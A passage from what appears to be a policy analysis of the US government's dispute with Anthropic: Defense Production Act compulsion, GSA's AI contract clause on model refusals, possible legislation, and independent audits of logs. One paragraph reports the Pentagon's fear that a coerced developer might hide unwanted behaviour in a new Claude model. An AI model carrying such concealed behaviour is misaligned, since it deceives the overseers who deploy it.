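Forcing Anthropic to train a new model would be much harder to justify. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, notes that some agencies believe they can make companies supply things they don't normally make, but he argues that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulations partly support him, since by default a company may refuse an order for an item it does not supply. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also distrust claims of vast power based on ambiguous statutes, and the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine against President Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to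 include developing a critical technology.

A demand for Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would raise a similar problem. The weights already exist, but Anthropic normally sells access to its model and keeps the weights. A court could therefore decide that a copy for the government to keep and alter is a new product.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, finding that it sought authority Congress had chosen not to grant. The government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which is newer and more specific than the statute the FBI relied on. Forcing a company to retrain its model might violate the First Amendment if choosing how a model responds counts as expression, which the Supreme Court has not decided.

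Forcing Anthropic to train a model could also cause practical problems. The Department feared that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a new version of Claude, and it would have more reason to fear this if Anthropic's staff had trained the model against their will. The Act exempts employment contracts, so the engineers who knew how to do the work could resign.

An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that forcing a change to either the contract or the model would be "without precedent under the history of the DPA". The lack of precedent does not make it illegal, but it would give a company grounds to ask a court for an urgent order. The company would probably comply under protest in the meantime, because refusal can be a crime. Rozenshtein points out that this uncertainty gives the government leverage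 even if it never issues a DPA order.

Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation. The designation treated Claude as too dangerous to use, which was hard to reconcile with the threat to compel Anthropic to supply it because it was essential. Compulsion would at least have kept Anthropic as a paid supplier and made the President openly responsible for overriding its terms.

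Congress extended the Act through September 2026, and public reports do not clearly show whether it has since renewed Title I, which contains the powers of compulsion. On 8 October the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, which funds production, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Congress has usually extended the two titles together, so Title I is probably still in force, though the refinery funding does not prove it. President Trump also invoked the Act in June for munitions and supply chains. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes his finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". That phrase comes from the Act's section on voluntary agreements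 between companies, so it does not suggest that he planned to compel an AI developer.

### GSA's draft and what became of it

GSA published its first draft clause on 6 March, a week after the Department broke with Anthropic. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant for the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts from which agencies across the government can order. It would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for as long as the contract lasted. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would override any conflicting supplier terms.

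These terms would have overridden a usage policy like Anthropic's. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) adds that they would also have affected filters that go beyond what the law requires. But the draft stated that suppliers did not have to retrain their models or alter the weights. A model trained to refuse to profile Americans in bulk could therefore have kept refusing, although an agency might have argued that the refusal came from a discretionary policy.

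GSA changed the clause substantially before adopting it.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government may do | Anything lawful | Only the work defined in the contract or order | No reported return to the March wording |
| Refusals based on the supplier's policies | Banned | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |
| Contracts covered | Any that involve AI | Those in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Those in which the government buys a language model or a product that relies on one |
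| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow "Unbiased AI Principles" | A duty to "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
| Suspending use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) attributes the June changes to industry criticism of the unlimited licence, the clause's broad scope, a ban on foreign AI components and GSA's informal way of making the rule. In August, the contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but still wanted clearer limits on what the clause covered.

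Most of the later criticism concerned other subjects. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia disliked the rules on "unbiased" models and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the whole clause. Four civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also objected to the rules on "unbiased" models.

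GSA removed most of those rules from the final version, but agencies may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of EFF doesn't know what that phrase means. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thinks the clause leaves some room, though less than the drafts did, for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". The worry is reasonable, especially since an agency can now suspend a model at any time. An official could press a supplier over its restrictions without invoking an any-lawful-use clause.

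GSA issued the final clause in late September as a deviation from its regulations, which let it act before a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October and remains GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or writes it into regulation. GSA had not announced dates for the rulemaking when Will reported on it. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA also planned to include it in a 6 November update to the Multiple Award Schedule.

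### From negotiating to leaving the market

A standard clause like the March draft makes refusing much more expensive. Suppose a company sells its model to 20 civilian agencies for $5 million a year each, and one of them wants a use that the company forbids. If the company negotiates with each agency separately, refusing costs it at most $5 million a year. If every agency must use the same any-lawful-use clause, refusing costs it $100 million a year, even though the other 19 agencies may only want help with letters and spreadsheets.

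The company would lose indirect sales too. The March draft made the contractor responsible for any AI provider its product relied on. The clause would also have overridden that provider's terms of service. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes this as reversing GSA's decade-long effort to accommodate commercial software terms. Many resellers would probably have chosen a developer that accepted the clause.

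Under the March draft, contractors could still negotiate, but only when an agency placed an order. The two could then agree to revise several paragraphs, including the one containing the licence. A farm agency that wanted Claude could therefore have accepted Anthropic's two restrictions without affecting its own work. GSA removed this option in June, but it also removed the any-lawful-use licence, so the changes probably helped suppliers overall.

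Under the June wording, the scope of work limits use much as a usage restriction would. If an agency orders a model to summarise benefit claims, its licence does not extend to tracking claimants' movements. But the agency usually writes the first version of the scope. An immigration agency could describe the work as "analysing location data" without mentioning how many people's data it meant. The final clause still overrides conflicting supplier policies, so a company would need to read each order and raise any objection before accepting it. A company selling through a reseller might never see the order.

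The company would also have difficulty discovering a breach. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, which let the supplier's staff look at government data only when strictly necessary, and the June draft kept limits on human access. The final clause also defines "government usage context", which covers records that exist because an agency used the model and that reveal how it works. A supplier's log of suspicious requests would probably fit that definition. These rules protect secrets that agencies have good reason to keep, but they leave each agency to monitor its own compliance.

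Even so, the GSA process compares well with the Department's. GSA published its terms, took public comments, and dropped the two most contentious terms in about three months without threatening anyone. But GSA had less at stake, since its clause was not written for a war. Companies also shared a commercial interest in opposing the March draft, and they might not share one in defending a limit on surveillance.

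Eight days after the clause took effect, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, even though the Department still excluded Claude as a security risk. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that federal agencies will get 40 percent off usage-based prices for Claude, with no minimum purchase.

### What Congress could settle

Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, and that Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had done so. A statute would cover every supplier's models and any the government built for itself. The Secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09, but he could not rewrite a statute, and he could waive it only if Congress let him.

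In mid-2026, a Senate panel approved a set of rules on autonomous weapons, Arms Control Today reported. This is the furthest known legislative step on the issue, but the rules have no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or Congress overrides his veto. If Congress wrote the 2023 directive into law, the Department would have to keep its tests and senior reviews, but it could still field a weapon that selects and kills people by itself. To match Anthropic's restriction, a law would have to require an officer to approve each lethal attack, probably with an exception for supervised missile defense. Under either version, an any-lawful-use clause would not cover uses that broke the new rule.

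For surveillance, Congress has a model in the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill on data purchases that the House passed in 2024. The bill expired at the end of that Congress, so the House would have to pass it again. Its supporters have leverage in the fight over reviving Section 702 in the fiscal 2027 defense bill, because the defense bill's managers need votes for the surveillance powers.

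Congress could protect suppliers from retaliation with a short amendment to § 4713 providing that openly insisting on a contract term is not, by itself, a way to "manipulate" a product. That would reverse the D.C. Circuit's reading while leaving the Department free to buy from someone else. When Congress next renews the Defense Production Act, it could also specify whether the President may strike out a supplier's usage restrictions. If it decided that he may, a company would have a much weaker claim that it was only waiting for lawmakers.

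The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. A Democratic majority will control the committees, so it can hold hearings and demand the contracts that Senator Warren asked for in July. That may be its most useful power in the short run, since nobody outside the deals knows what most suppliers have agreed to.

Passing new limits will be harder. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and an override needs two-thirds of both chambers. A provision in the annual defense bill has better prospects than a separate bill because presidents are reluctant to reject the whole package, although Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him. The new Congress will write its first defense bill from the start for fiscal 2028 and will probably finish it in late 2027. Suppliers and agencies are therefore likely to depend on contracts for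 at least another year.

### Several suppliers, or a model of the government's own

The Department has already begun to spread its work among several suppliers, which weakens the argument that one company could force the military to accept its terms. Contracts can also make switching easier. GSA's March draft would have required suppliers to use open data formats and let agencies export their documents, conversation histories and knowledge bases in a form that another system could read. Suppliers would also have had to make reasonable efforts to offer a new major version alongside the old one for 30 days before replacing it. Terms like these might have shortened the seven months the Department took to remove Claude.

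Competition among suppliers does little to preserve limits on use, because the Department can do whatever the loosest contract allows unless the stricter suppliers have a much better model.

The government could avoid suppliers' terms almost entirely by running a model itself. It could train one, which would be expensive, or use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. The developer could not alter or withdraw a copy the government already had. It could attach conditions to its licence but could not see whether anyone followed them. GSA's final clause makes using open models somewhat easier by exempting some open components from its rules on foreign control. Will reports that the exemption covers models whose developers also publish the code and training data, but not those that release only the weights.

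GSA's March draft took a middle course, under which the government would have owned any customised model that a supplier developed specifically for it, while the supplier kept the underlying model. An agency could have stopped the supplier from reusing the customised version, but would still have depended on that supplier for the next generation.

A government-run model would satisfy Hegseth's and Michael's objection to private control, but it would also remove the check that suppliers provide. No supplier could refuse a term, publish its reasons or win a concession like OpenAI's clause on purchased data. Only the law and official overseers would limit how the Department used the model.

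### Giving the checks to an independent body

An independent auditor with a security clearance could inspect the logs, whether the limit came from a contract or a statute. The auditor would also need the right to report a breach to the supplier and Congress.

Suppose officials hold 20,000 sessions with a model each month and the auditor reads 200 at random. If one session in 100 breaks the rules, the auditor has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one breach. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance falls to about 18 percent. Random checks therefore expose routine breaches much more reliably than rare ones. The auditor could improve the odds by starting with sessions that monitoring software had flagged, for example with Claude Gov's risk scores.

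The auditor also needs protection from the people it audits. The Department's inspector general has the right kind of access, but President Trump dismissed the previous one in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. The Government Accountability Office answers to Congress and would be harder for him to pressure. But it normally studies whole programmes after the fact, and would need new staff and authority to read logs every month.

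Britain already has independent checks for one of the two disputed subjects. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, its intelligence agencies generally need a warrant to keep and search a "bulk personal dataset", a set of personal data about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agency. This applies even if the agency bought the data. A minister issues the warrant, and a senior judge serving as a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's staff then inspect how the agencies use the data. In 2024, Parliament loosened the rules for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy.

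An American agency that bought a million people's location records would face no equivalent step. The British system allows such profiling if a minister and a judge approve it, though the judge reviews the minister's reasons instead of deciding afresh. The system covers the intelligence agencies but not the armed forces' choice of weapons. But Parliament sets the rule and somebody outside the agency can inspect the records, so the public does not have to rely on a software company to notice a breach.
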